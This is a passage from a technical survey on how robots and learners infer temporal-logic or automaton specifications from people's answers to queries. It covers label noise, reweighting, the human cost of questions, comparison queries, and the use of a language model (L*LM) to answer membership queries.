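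L* and Roy and Huang's learner need similar numbers of labels on this task. L* needs 23 with the leaner rule, while Roy and Huang's learner asked 20 membership queries, or 16 with a hint. The task suits L* because it has only two propositions and its DFA has only three states. Adding a third, irrelevant proposition would double the number of possible steps and raise L*'s count to 47. The extra proposition would also enlarge the class of formulas, but in Roy and Huang's experiments the number of labels grew only roughly with the logarithm of the class's size.

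For a human teacher, comparison with rivals therefore seems the best of the three when the task probably has a short formula. The teacher only has to judge executions, and a computer finds the ones that distinguish the rivals. Comparison also catches formulas that are too strict, which watching the robot doesn't. But it requires the target to be in the learner's class, so L* has an advantage when no formula expresses the task. For example, "wipe the table an even number of times" has no LTLf formula, so a learner of formulas can compare rivals forever without finding it. If each step either wipes the table or doesn't, L* finds the right DFA with five labels and one equivalence query, although somebody still has to answer that query.

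## Wrong, unsure and inconsistent answers

When a formula is compared with its rivals, people don't have to answer the hardest question, but every answer they give must still be right. Roy and Huang's learner deletes every formula that disagrees with a label, so one wrong label can permanently delete the target and everything equivalent to it. If a person mislabels 5% of executions at random, the 16 or so labels in a typical run on free traces are all right with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, so the learner would lose the target in more than half of its runs. Roy and Huang assume correct labels and leave noisy ones to future work.

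The learner may not notice that it has ruled out the correct candidate. Suppose the target is candidate 2, a bowl and a plate in either order, and the person absent-mindedly accepts the bowl alone. That leaves candidates 1 and 4. The robot asks about p, b, then f. The person correctly accepts it, so the robot settles on candidate 1, which doesn't require a plate.

### Lowering weights instead of deleting formulas

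A learner can instead keep every candidate and adjust their weights after each answer. If the person errs 10% of the time, the learner multiplies the weight of each candidate that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other candidate by 0.1, then rescales so that the weights sum to 1. If the four candidates start with equal weights and the person accepts "b", candidates 1 and 4 rise to 0.45 each and candidates 2 and 3 fall to 0.05 each.

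The table shows what happens after the same mistake. The target is candidate 2, the first answer is wrong, and the rest are right. The learner always asks the most informative question.

| Question | Answer | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | yes (wrong) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| b, p, f | yes | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| b, f | no | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
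| b | no | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| b, p, f | yes | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| b | no | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

After two answers, the learner is fairly confident in the wrong formula. The third answer contradicts that formula, and the learner recovers. With perfect answers, two questions would have been enough, so the mistake and the precautions against it added four more.

Errors also reduce what each question is worth. Part of the entropy of an answer is now noise, which would remain even if the learner knew the target. The gain is therefore

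H(answer) − H(answer, given the target)

With a 10% error rate, a question that splits the candidates evenly yields 0.53 bits (1 − 0.47) instead of 1. At 20%, it yields 0.28 bits. Repeating a question yields nothing if answers are always right, but with a 10% error rate, asking about "b" again after the first "yes" in the table would yield 0.21 bits.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses this kind of noisy search. Nowak assumes that each answer is wrong with probability at most α < 1/2, and that errors are independent even when the learner repeats a question. The learner multiplies weights by 1 − β and β, as above, but should set β larger than α, so that it assumes somewhat more errors than the person makes. The odds against the target then never rise on average, whichever questions the learner asks.

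To guarantee fast progress, Nowak needs a condition on the candidates. The learner must be able to get from any trace to any other through a chain in which each step changes the verdict of only one candidate. The table-laying candidates satisfy this. No candidate accepts the run in which the robot does nothing, and the traces "b, f", "b, p, f", "p, b, f" and "p, b" then add candidates 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time. The remaining traces are one step away from this chain. For N candidates and n questions, a slightly randomised version of the learner then ends with the wrong formula with probability at most N e^(−λn), where for these candidates

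λ = ¼ (1 − β(1 − α)/(1 − β) − α(1 − β)/β)

With α = 0.1, the best choice is β = 0.25, which gives λ = 0.1. The bound on the number of questions needed to keep the risk below 5% is then 44. Six were enough in the table, so the bound is very conservative, but it grows only with the logarithm of N.

The small constant ε in Shah and colleagues' update rule gives similar protection. In their two-formula example with ε = 0.01, wrongly accepting the bowl alone multiplies the odds in favour of the looser formula by 400, while a correct rejection divides them by only 114. The robot would need two correct rejections to make the right formula more probable again, which would use up the other two of the three questions in their user study.

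### Asking again

The simpler repair is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. With three votes and a 10% error rate, the probability that at least two votes are wrong, and so the majority is wrong, is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. For the 16 labels at a 5% error rate, taking three votes on each label raises the chance that all 16 are right from 44% to 89%, but the person has to give 48 answers.

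In the bounds Nowak can prove, repetition is less efficient than reweighting as the number of candidates grows, and he conjectures that the extra questions are unavoidable. The table shows why. The reweighting learner repeated only the questions whose answers still mattered and never repeated "b, f".

Neither method corrects a person who makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the person assumes that a plate is already on the table, and so accepts the bowl alone whenever the robot shows it. Three votes give a unanimous wrong answer, and a reweighting learner that counts them as independent raises the odds of candidate 1 against candidate 2 by a factor of 729. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, call such errors *persistent*. They consider repeating a question very sensible when random interference corrupts the answers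 on their way to the learner, but insufficient when errors are persistent.

The learner has to ask different but related questions to overcome persistent errors. Suppose the person is always wrong about the bowl alone but right about everything else. If the robot never repeats a question, it can ask about "b", "b, p, f", "b, f", "b, f, p", "f, b" and "f, b, p". Candidate 2 then agrees with five of the six answers and candidate 1 with four, and candidate 2 ends with 89% of the weight. Angluin and colleagues describe a 1995 algorithm by Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld that uses groups of related queries in this way. It learns DFAs approximately even when a large share of the labels are persistently wrong, if the errors are random.

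The person who imagines a plate errs consistently. They will also accept "b, f" and "f, b", so their verdicts match those of someone who really wants only a bowl. No choice of executions can tell the two people apart. The robot would have to ask about the plate in words, or show a table on which the absence of a plate is obvious.

Angluin and colleagues let an adversary choose which traces get wrong labels, up to a limit on their number and total length. They prove that a learner can still identify any DFA exactly in polynomial time. Flipping the labels of a few traces produces another DFA that isn't much larger, so the learner can still handle it. But the proof requires correct answers to equivalence queries, including valid counterexamples, which someone who mislabels single executions is unlikely to provide.

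### A blur between a 5 and a 7

The best-known test of synthesised questions on people failed. Baum and Lang had first studied query learning with a neural network supplying the labels. *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used* (1992) reports their attempt to learn to recognise handwritten digits by asking people about images the algorithm generated. According to Angluin and colleagues, a typical query showed a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7", and people's answers were very inconsistent. Ko's 2016 seminar slides, *Active Learning*, describe the images as hybrids without any recognisable symbol.

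These images were difficult because they looked like nothing anyone had seen before and lay near the boundary between two digits. The first problem depends on how the learner makes its questions. In *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification* (2019), a human annotator labeled generated sentences by sentiment. Measured by annotation time, generating sentences could beat other ways of choosing what to label.

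The first problem should also affect traces less than images. Each step of a trace lists named facts, so "b, p" means a bowl and then a plate, even if that order is unusual. The closest equivalent to a hybrid digit is an execution that the robot can't perform, and a search that takes only steps the environment allows never produces one. The dinner-table user study is also mildly encouraging, though it involved only five familiar objects.

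The second problem applies here more directly, because a learner that has narrowed down its candidates is left with formulas that differ only on unusual cases. But a case the robot is unsure about may be easy for the person. For example, the robot may give the bowl alone a 50% chance of being acceptable while its owner is certain that dinner needs a plate.

Numbers are different because, as the robot narrows the range, its questions get closer to the value where the person is least sure. In the earlier example with a 42-second charging deadline, the sixth bisection question shows an arrival at 42.19 seconds. Suppose the person accepts an arrival exactly at the deadline half the time, one second late 27% of the time, and three seconds late 5% of the time. The table shows what each question is worth if every deadline in the remaining range is equally likely.

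| Arrival shown (seconds) | Width of remaining range (seconds) | Gain with perfect judgement (bits) | Gain with blurred judgement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 45 | 30 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 37.5 | 15 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 41.25 | 7.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 43.125 | 3.75 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 42.1875 | 1.875 | 1 | 0.05 |

A learner that ignores the person's limits would treat the first and last answers as equally reliable, although the last is close to a coin toss.

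### Questions that a person can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a robot trying to learn how fast it should move ends up asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. The person picks the better of two trajectories the robot shows. From these choices the robot learns a numerical reward, not a formula, but the reasoning also applies to membership queries.

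The gain formula above ranks the questions. Its first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and its second is the uncertainty the person would have when answering, averaged over what the person might want. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently, so the formula needs no separate term for how easy a question is to answer.

If the person's error rate is the same for every trace, subtracting the second term lowers all the scores equally, so the learner asks the same question as it would without the subtraction. The ranking changes only when some traces are harder to judge than others. With equal weights on the four table-laying candidates, "b" is a better question than "b, p" if the person always answers correctly. But if the person misjudges "b" 10% of the time and "b, p" only 2% of the time, asking about "b" gains 0.53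 bits and asking about "b, p" gains 0.69, so the learner should ask about "b, p".

Bıyık and colleagues compared their method with *volume removal*, a popular rule that picks the question expected to eliminate the most possible rewards. They prove that the rule is optimized by a useless question, one that shows the same trajectory twice. A person can only pick at random between identical options, but under this rule the random answer still counts as information. In practice the search usually stops at some other question, often one with two nearly identical options.

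Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot arm. In each experiment, a participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced a given question.

| Measure | Result for the information-gain questions |
|---|---|
| Ease of choosing, on a seven-point scale | rated easier in all three settings |
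| Questions whose options looked the same | significantly fewer for the car and the tossing robot |
| Behaviour the robot learned | preferred for the car and the tossing robot; not tested on the arm |

These results show that accounting for the person's uncertainty makes questions easier and improves what the robot learns. However, the new method was compared with one that has a known flaw. In simulation, the new method's questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions, although the robot learns much less from random ones. The method also needs a model of when people find a choice hard, and Bıyık and colleagues name the model's accuracy as their main limitation. They assume that a choice gets harder as the two options' rewards get closer. A trace either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a method that learns formulas has to estimate difficulty from something else,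 such as the trace's length or how narrowly it misses a threshold.

The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the gain of each question and prove that, under their assumptions, the robot should stop exactly when the result is negative for every remaining question. If the penalty for each question about the charger is 0.1 bits, the robot asks the first five and stops before the sixth.

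### "I don't know"

Forcing an unsure person to answer yes or no produces errors that mislead the learner. If the person may say "I don't know", the learner can leave the weights unchanged and ask another question. For example, if the person can't decide about the bowl alone, the robot asks about "b, p, f" instead, which separates candidates 1 and 2 from candidates 3 and 4. It then finishes by asking about "b, f" or "b, p".

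This fails if the person is unsure about every table without a plate. Candidates 1 and 2 differ only on b, "b, f" and "f, b", so no question the person can answer separates them. Angluin and colleagues define success in such cases as finding a *nonstrictly correct* hypothesis, one that agrees with the target wherever the teacher gave an answer. They argue that it doesn't matter how the final hypothesis classifies a blur between a 5 and a 7, since a person can't classify it.

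That seems right for blurs, which hardly anyone has to read. It is less convincing for a robot that acts on the formula, because a planner working from candidate 1 will choose the bowl alone to save effort. Keeping both formulas and performing only executions that both accept would be safer. Angluin and colleagues describe a 1994 model that fits this idea, the *consistently ignorant teacher*, in which the learner must also reproduce the "I don't know" answers. The learner can do this with a set of formulas, answering "yes" if all of them accept, "no" if all of them reject, and "I don't know" otherwise. Candidates 1 and 2 together describe someone who is unsure whether the plate is required.

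An unsure answer can also be evidence. In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, people could call two trajectories "about equal". With their settings, a person gives this answer 46% of the time when the two are equally good, but only 10% of the time when one is better by three units of reward, so the answer suggests that the rewards are close. Similarly, "I'm not sure" about an arrival at 42 seconds suggests a deadline near 42. Allowing the option reduced wrong answers in every simulated environment, but the researchers left it out of the user studies.

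### Automata from incomplete answers

L* can't simply skip a question, because it finds states by comparing complete rows of labels. Take the earlier run, in which the target is a bowl with the plate before it, and suppose the person has no opinion about any execution with a second bowl. Three of the rows then look like this:

| Beginning | Acceptable as it stands | Acceptable after adding b | Acceptable after adding pb |
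|---|---|---|---|
| ε | no | no | yes |
| p | no | yes | yes |
| b | no | ? | ? |

The row for b is compatible with the rows for ε and p, which differ from each other, so the learner has to decide which state b leads to. Each choice gives a DFA with three states. One accepts any bowl that follows a plate, and the other also accepts two bowls with no plate. Both fit every answer the person gave, whereas complete answers led to a single DFA with four states.

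Grinchtein and Leucker (2006), in *Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers*, extended L* to teachers who can't answer some queries. Leucker and Neider (2012), in *Learning Minimal Deterministic Automata from Inexperienced Teachers*, survey and improve algorithms for this setting. They explain that an answer may be missing because that part of the system is unspecified or unobservable, or because finding the answer would take too many resources. Moeller, Wiener and colleagues (2023), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher*, consider teachers who have only a finite set of tests, or have other gaps in their knowledge. Their program uses a constraint solver to fill in the missing labels.

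This flexibility has two drawbacks. Gold proved in 1978 that finding a smallest DFA that fits incomplete labels is NP-hard, so the efficiency of L* is no longer guaranteed. The learner also fills in missing labels in whatever way keeps the automaton small, regardless of what the person would prefer. This is harmless in the example as long as the robot has only one bowl, but it would matter if the missing labels were for executions the robot can perform.

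In the most recent of these models, the teacher can say "if this trace is accepted, so is that one", which is more useful than "don't know". Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026) designed it, in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, for a program verification problem that can have many correct solutions. Their teacher is a program, but people reason this way too. Someone who can't decide whether a bowl is enough may still be sure that adding a fork wouldn't make it worse. That rules out candidate 4, which accepts "b" and rejects "b, f", even though the person hasn't judged either execution.

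### Slips, open questions and changes of mind

All of these methods assume one fixed target behind the answers. If a person rejects the bowl alone on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday, the learner can detect the conflict but not its cause. One answer may have been a slip, in which case a third answer helps. The person may also never have decided whether a plate is necessary. Asking them repeatedly could then produce a stable answer that doesn't reflect any earlier preference, and the robot might do better to accept "I don't know".

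The studies so far avoid this second case because the researchers fixed participants' preferences or helped to settle them. Shah and colleagues told participants which table setting to teach, and Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the relevant features beforehand to encourage consistent answers.

If the person has changed their mind, both answers were right when they gave them. A learner that deletes candidates can't follow such a change, because it has already deleted the new target. A reweighting learner can, but slowly. At the end of the six questions in the first table, candidate 2 is 81 times as likely as candidate 1. If the person now wants only a bowl, two answers that separate these candidates make them equally likely, and a third puts candidate 1 ahead. After a longer dialogue, the correction would take more answers. Giving older answers less weight speeds this up, but it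 also discounts correct answers from someone who hasn't changed their mind. When the robot notices the conflict, it may be simpler for it to mention the earlier verdict and ask whether to follow that one or the new one.

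## What the questions cost people

Repeating a question protects a learner from slips, but it takes up more of the person's time. Evaluations of the systems described so far mostly count questions, which leaves out much of the work. The cost to the person has at least five parts:

- the number of questions
- the time it takes to watch or read each one
- the mental effort of deciding
- the annoyance of being interrupted
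- the expertise needed to understand the question

Time per question probably varies the most. A robot arm may need minutes to lay a table, while a person can read "b, then p" in seconds. If an execution takes three minutes and a written trace takes ten seconds to judge, the two questions needed to choose between the four table-laying candidates take six minutes on the arm. The 31 labels that L\* needs for the same task take about five minutes with written traces, not counting its equivalence queries.

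A learner that asks fewer questions can keep the robot busy for longer. With the earlier weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 for candidates 1 to 4, a learner that starts with "b, p" asks 1.8 questions and has the robot place 3.1 objects on average. A learner that starts with "b" always asks two questions and has the robot place exactly three objects. If only placing objects takes time, the second learner is slightly quicker. If the robot also has to clear the table after each question, and clearing takes more than half as long as placing one object, the first learner is quicker.

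### Seventeen seconds for a label

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) timed people as they answered a robot's questions. Eighteen participants taught Simon, a two-armed humanoid robot, to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda. They demonstrated each skill twice by moving Simon's arm, and Simon then asked two questions about it. In a *label query*, which is a membership query, Simon performs the skill and asks whether that was right. A *demonstration query* asks the person to show the skill from a new starting position. A *feature query* asks about one aspect of the skill in general.

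| Type | Example | Asking (seconds) | Answering (seconds) | Ranked easiest | Ranked hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 4 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 | 24.1 | 3 | 7 |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 | 7.2 | 5 | 7 |

Labeling an execution took about 17 seconds, and the person spent four fifths of that time watching it. Showing the execution faster, or in simulation, would therefore save more time than making the question easier. Feature queries took about the same total time, although some participants didn't understand them at first. Excluding those cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds.

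More participants ranked label queries easiest than either other type, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant. The researchers also paired each type of question with a single skill, so pouring cereal may have been easier to judge than pouring soda. The clearest result was that 13 of the 18 participants ranked feature queries smartest.

People also ask mostly feature queries when they are the learners. In a separate experiment, 12 people watched videos of four unfamiliar tasks and could ask the experimenter anything except what the tasks were for. Each person asked roughly 41 questions in a session of about 25 minutes. Of the questions, 82% were about features, 14% were requests for a label and 4% were requests for a demonstration. One participant held up a green circle and asked whether the top one had to be green, which is a superset query in Angluin's terms.

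This suggests that a robot that only shows executions leaves out the type of question people find most natural. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend feature queries as the main type, but say these are the hardest to generate in a form people can interpret. This may be less of a problem for temporal logic than for arm movements, because the propositions already have names. A learner with a template can easily turn the clause ¬b U p into "does the plate have to go down before the bowl?"

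The ease rankings don't show that label queries can teach a robot valid ways of doing a task that people might never demonstrate. One of Simon's two ways of pouring cereal was valid but unlike every demonstration the participants gave, probably because they found it hard to move the arm into that position. However, a physical label query can make a mess if the answer is "no". Cakmak and Thomaz suggest performing a skill in stages and asking after each one whether it is right so far, which would also show which part was wrong.

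A short answer can leave out a condition. One participant wrote in the questionnaire that their "yes" applied only to a full box of cereal. They hadn't told Simon this because they doubted it would understand.

### Errors in reading and writing formulas

Showing the person a formula would save the time spent watching, but few people have the expertise this requires. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience pointed it out. They drafted questions with the help of 90 students, then tested three further groups. Two were made up of students from a university logic course, and the third of researchers who had used or studied LTL, most of whom worked in formal methods. The table shows how often each group made mistakes.

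| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The first row comes from adding up the misconceptions the researchers counted, so it may miss other errors. The rows also aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks used different formulas. Still, these were short formulas about three lights or a toy locomotive, and the students had taken lectures on the subject.

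Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11, thought that "until" doesn't require its right-hand side to happen. Someone with this misconception would read ¬b U p as allowing a table with nothing on it. Another question asked for a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state". Several people, including some researchers, wrote the equivalent of

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

which says that at some point the light is on and never comes on again. It also accepts a light that flashes five times before going off for good. Someone who made this mistake could read the formula again and still approve it, but they would reject a trace with five flashes at once.

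This indirectly supports membership queries. Even the first task in the table requires people to read a formula, whereas someone answering a membership query only has to know what they want. But every task in the study involved a formula, so the study doesn't show whether people make fewer errors when they judge traces without one, or how tiring that is.

The format of the trace matters too. The 57 students saw each state as a set of letters, and 13 of their responses showed confusion about this notation. The other two groups saw pictures joined by arrows. No group saw both formats, so the study can't show how much the pictures helped. A drawing of a bowl followed by a drawing of a plate seems less likely to confuse a person laying a table than {b}; {p}.

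### Asking about scenarios while merging states

Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues (2008), in *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction*, designed their questions for the future users of a piece of software. A user provides a few scenarios, such as a train starting, stopping and opening its doors. The program, whose name is short for "query-driven state merging", builds an automaton that accepts only these scenarios and their beginnings. It then generalises by merging pairs of states:

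1. It chooses two states and works out the automaton that would result from merging them.
2. If the new automaton accepts a scenario that the user has ruled out, the program abandons the merge.
3. Otherwise, it takes the shortest route to one of the states and adds what is known to follow the other. If the current automaton doesn't accept the result, it asks the user about it.
4. If the user accepts every such scenario, the program keeps the merge. If the user rejects one, it adds this as a negative example and starts again.

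Suppose the program considers merging the state after "start, stop" with the initial state. In the known scenario, the doors open after the stop, so the program asks whether they may also open before the train has moved. If the user says yes, the merged automaton also allows the train to start and stop any number of times, which the program never asked about. A few answers can therefore decide whether infinitely many traces are allowed, and some of those decisions may be wrong.

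The questions take the form "after this, may the system continue with that?", with a diagram of the events. If only part of the continuation is acceptable, the user can mark where it goes wrong. This is more informative than a plain "no" because it labels both the acceptable beginning and the first bad event.

The order in which the program tries merges greatly affects the number of questions. A fixed order produces many merges that the user has to reject. A strategy called *blue-fringe* scores possible merges by how well the existing labels agree and tries the best one first. The table compares the two strategies on three standard examples from software engineering. The last column adds what an analyst already knows, such as models of existing components.

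| System | States | Questions, fixed order | Questions, blue-fringe | Questions, blue-fringe with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | 10 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Train | 17 | 87 | 10 | 5 |
| Phone | 23 | 177 | 23 | 10 |

Blue-fringe found the right automaton every time, while the fixed order failed on the mine pump and the phone. But a program that knew the correct automaton answered all the questions. Dupont and colleagues had also used their own tool to find scenarios missing from the initial collections and added them before they began counting, which is work a real user would also have to do.

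Supplying the prior knowledge also takes work. One requirement, G(moving → doorsClosed), rules out every scenario in which the doors are open while the train is moving. The end user no longer has to answer questions about those scenarios, but an analyst has to write the formula, and the students in *Little Tricky Logic* got nearly half of such translations wrong.

As applied here, the method also assumes that every beginning of an acceptable scenario is acceptable. This assumption suits rules about what must not happen, but not F b, which a run satisfies only once the bowl is down. Dupont and colleagues note that the algorithm itself would work without this assumption.

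### One decision for several traces

People may need to judge only a few traces when a learner constructs them, but someone who checks a specification against recorded behaviour may face hundreds. *Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis* (2003) presents Cable, a tool that groups similar traces so that a person can judge them a group at a time. On average, this took less than a third as many decisions as judging every trace separately, and in one case it took 28 instead of 224.

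How much work grouping saves depends on whether the groups match the distinctions the person cares about. The table-laying robot's 16 traces fall into eight groups if the tool sorts them by which objects appear. Eight decisions are then enough for anyone who doesn't care about order. For someone who wants the plate before the bowl, two of the groups contain both acceptable and unacceptable traces. If this person labels either group from one example, some of the labels will be wrong. The tool should therefore show a few varied members of each group and let the person split it.

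Robots can also reduce the burden by interrupting less often. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) examined robots that ask a question at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the person invites one. According to *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, constant questions made the interaction undesirable in these user studies, and the researchers proposed letting the teacher decide when the robot may ask. In the 2012 study, the robot Simon waited for the participant to say "Do you have any questions?" Cakmak and Thomaz also report from earlier work that people sometimes ignore a robot's questions, especially ones they consider bad.

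A robot that waits for an invitation can save its questions and ask them in a batch, but it has to choose the whole batch before hearing any of the answers. Sometimes this requires no extra questions. The traces "b" and "b, p, f" together distinguish all four table-laying candidates, because each candidate gives a different pair of answers. But finding a charging deadline to within a second takes six questions if the robot can adapt each one to the last answer, and 63 if it asks about every arrival time in a single batch. Two batches of seven are a reasonable compromise, with 14 questions but only two interruptions. If the robot lists the arrival times in order, the person can mark where they become too late, which takes one decision per batch.

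### A label or a comparison

People may find it easier to say which of two executions is better than to say whether one is acceptable. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Ameesh Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) let a learner choose between the two types of question according to their cost. (Ameesh Shah is not one of the Shahs behind the dinner-table study.) They cite earlier research that found people answer comparisons more accurately, although each comparison is less informative.

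To use a comparison, the learner assumes that the person never prefers an unacceptable execution to an acceptable one. If the person prefers x to y, the learner can eliminate every candidate that accepts y and rejects x. Suppose the robot asks the person to compare "b" with "b, p, f". Preferring "b" eliminates only candidate 2, and preferring "b, p, f" eliminates only candidate 4. If the person finds the two equally good, candidates 1 and 3 remain. A label on either trace always eliminates two of the four. The person may also say that they can't compare the executions, which eliminates nothing.

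Let a be the cost of a label and b the cost of a comparison. The learner finds a promising question of each type and estimates a loss for it:

loss = (cost of the question / the larger of a and b) × (candidates left / candidates now)

The learner has two strategies for choosing questions. One judges each question by its worst possible answer, ignoring "can't compare", and the other uses past experience with each type of question. The learner gradually shifts toward the strategy that has worked better. In the example, the worst answer to a label question leaves two of the four candidates, and the worst answer to a comparison leaves three. The first strategy therefore favours the comparison if a label costs more than 1.5 times as much.

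Shah and colleagues tested this on the Tomita languages, seven small automata that researchers often use as benchmarks. A program answered the questions. The table shows averages when one label counts as eight comparisons. The last two columns, calculated from the published averages, give the combined total, measured in comparisons.

| Automaton | Labels, if the learner asks only for labels | Labels, mixed | Comparisons, mixed | Cost, labels only | Cost, mixed |
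|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 29 | 28 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58 | 38 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 54 | 47 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

The mixed learner always asked for fewer labels, but for automata 4 and 7 it asked for so many comparisons that the total cost went up. The loss formula may be partly responsible, because it can favour a low-cost question that is nearly useless. At this cost per comparison, a comparison that eliminates no candidates has a loss of 1/8, while a label that eliminates half of them has a loss of 1/2.

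The researchers themselves decided how much effort to assign to each type of question. With a physical robot, a comparison could easily take more effort than a label, because the person has to watch two executions. At Simon's pace, watching both would take 28 seconds. Comparisons make more sense if the person can see two short traces side by side, or if the robot asks them to compare each new execution with one they have already seen.

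### A language model in the person's place

A question takes a person the least effort when someone or something else answers it. In L\*LM, a language model answers membership queries using a written description of the task. The person writes the description and provides a few demonstrations, and the system returns a DFA. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues published L\*LM at a conference in 2025, and their 2024 preprint describes the method and experiments in detail.

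The system repeats the following steps a fixed number of times:

1. A solver finds two of the smallest DFAs that agree with all the labels so far.
2. The system picks a trace on which they disagree and asks the language model whether it is a positive example. It also asks about some random traces.
3. The model may reason in writing, but a grammar forces it to finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure". A "yes" or "no" becomes a new label. After "unsure", the system adds nothing and asks about another trace.
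4. When the system has used up its questions for this round, the solver returns a smallest DFA that agrees with the labels.
5. A second program, DISS (Demonstration Informed Specification Search), checks how well this DFA explains the demonstrations and proposes further labels for the next round.

DISS looks for surprises. Suppose the current DFA only requires the robot to reach a charger, but the person's demonstration takes a long way round some lava. The detour is surprising if lava doesn't matter, so DISS proposes that the direct path is unacceptable. To choose between DFAs, the system calculates an "energy" for each:

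U(D, ξ) = −log Pr(ξ | π_D) + λ · size(D)

The first term is large if someone trying to satisfy the DFA D, modelled by the policy π_D, would be unlikely to produce the demonstration ξ. The second term penalises large DFAs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system returns the DFA with the lowest energy.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this in one simulated world, an eight-by-eight grid where wind occasionally pushes the robot off course. The robot had to reach a charger, avoid lava, and dry off before charging if it had been in water. The system received two demonstrations and a description of either all three rules or only the first two. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a language model that is weak by current standards, answered up to 32 questions per round.

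The system never found a DFA with an energy as low as the correct one's without asking the language model questions. Energy generally fell as the number of questions rose. Many runs ended with the correct DFA, and others with one that was almost indistinguishable from it in that grid. The preprint shows these results as curves and doesn't give the number of successful runs.

Even when the description contained all three rules, the system needed 5 to 15 rounds to find a good DFA, so the demonstrations were still filling gaps or correcting errors. They could also make up for a missing rule, since leaving the drying rule out of the description made little difference to the version described above.

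Allowing "unsure" clearly improved the results. When the model had to answer yes or no, it often wrote that it was unsure and then answered anyway, and the resulting DFA had features that neither the description nor the examples justified. The researchers also tried L\* in place of the solver, but it never did better and often did worse. They attribute this to questions about irrelevant details, which give the model more chances to make up an answer. L\* also can't skip a question, so they counted "unsure" as "no", which probably put it at a further disadvantage.

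Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also tried asking the model for a whole DFA, and the results looked almost random. This was a reason to use membership queries instead, but it is weaker now because the models in Saha and colleagues' 2026 experiments correctly translated over 90% of clear requirements from a single prompt. L\*LM still guarantees that the final DFA agrees with every label the person has provided.

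The main risk is that the model answers a question that only the person can settle. In one session recorded in the preprint, the model had to answer yes or no. The third rule says that if the robot visits water, it must visit a drying tile before the charger. The system asked about a robot that charges first and then enters water. The rule's literal wording forbids this because the robot never dries off, but its purpose allows it because the robot was dry when it charged. The model answered yes after checking only that the robot had visited a charger. That may well be the answer the person wanted, but the model's check left out the rule that made the question difficult.

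Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say the model's common sense helps fill in unstated rules but is risky when a rule is unusual, and they warn that the model's biases could end up in the specification. Demonstrations can correct some of these errors, but not those that match the person's habits. Asking the model again doesn't help, because the system stores and reuses each answer.

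A better model will make fewer mistakes about what the description says, but it can't find a preference that the person never expressed. L\*LM leaves the "unsure" cases to the demonstrations. A system could instead pass them to the person, much as ConformalNL2LTL does when it translates instructions. Suppose the description is "put down the plate and the bowl", and the four table-laying candidates remain. The model can safely reject the bowl alone, which leaves candidates 2 and 3. It should answer "unsure" to "b, p", because the sentence doesn't mention order, so the person answers one question instead of two. If the model answers "yes" to "b, p", the person answers no questions, but someone who wanted the plate first won't discover the mistake until the robot puts down the bowl first.
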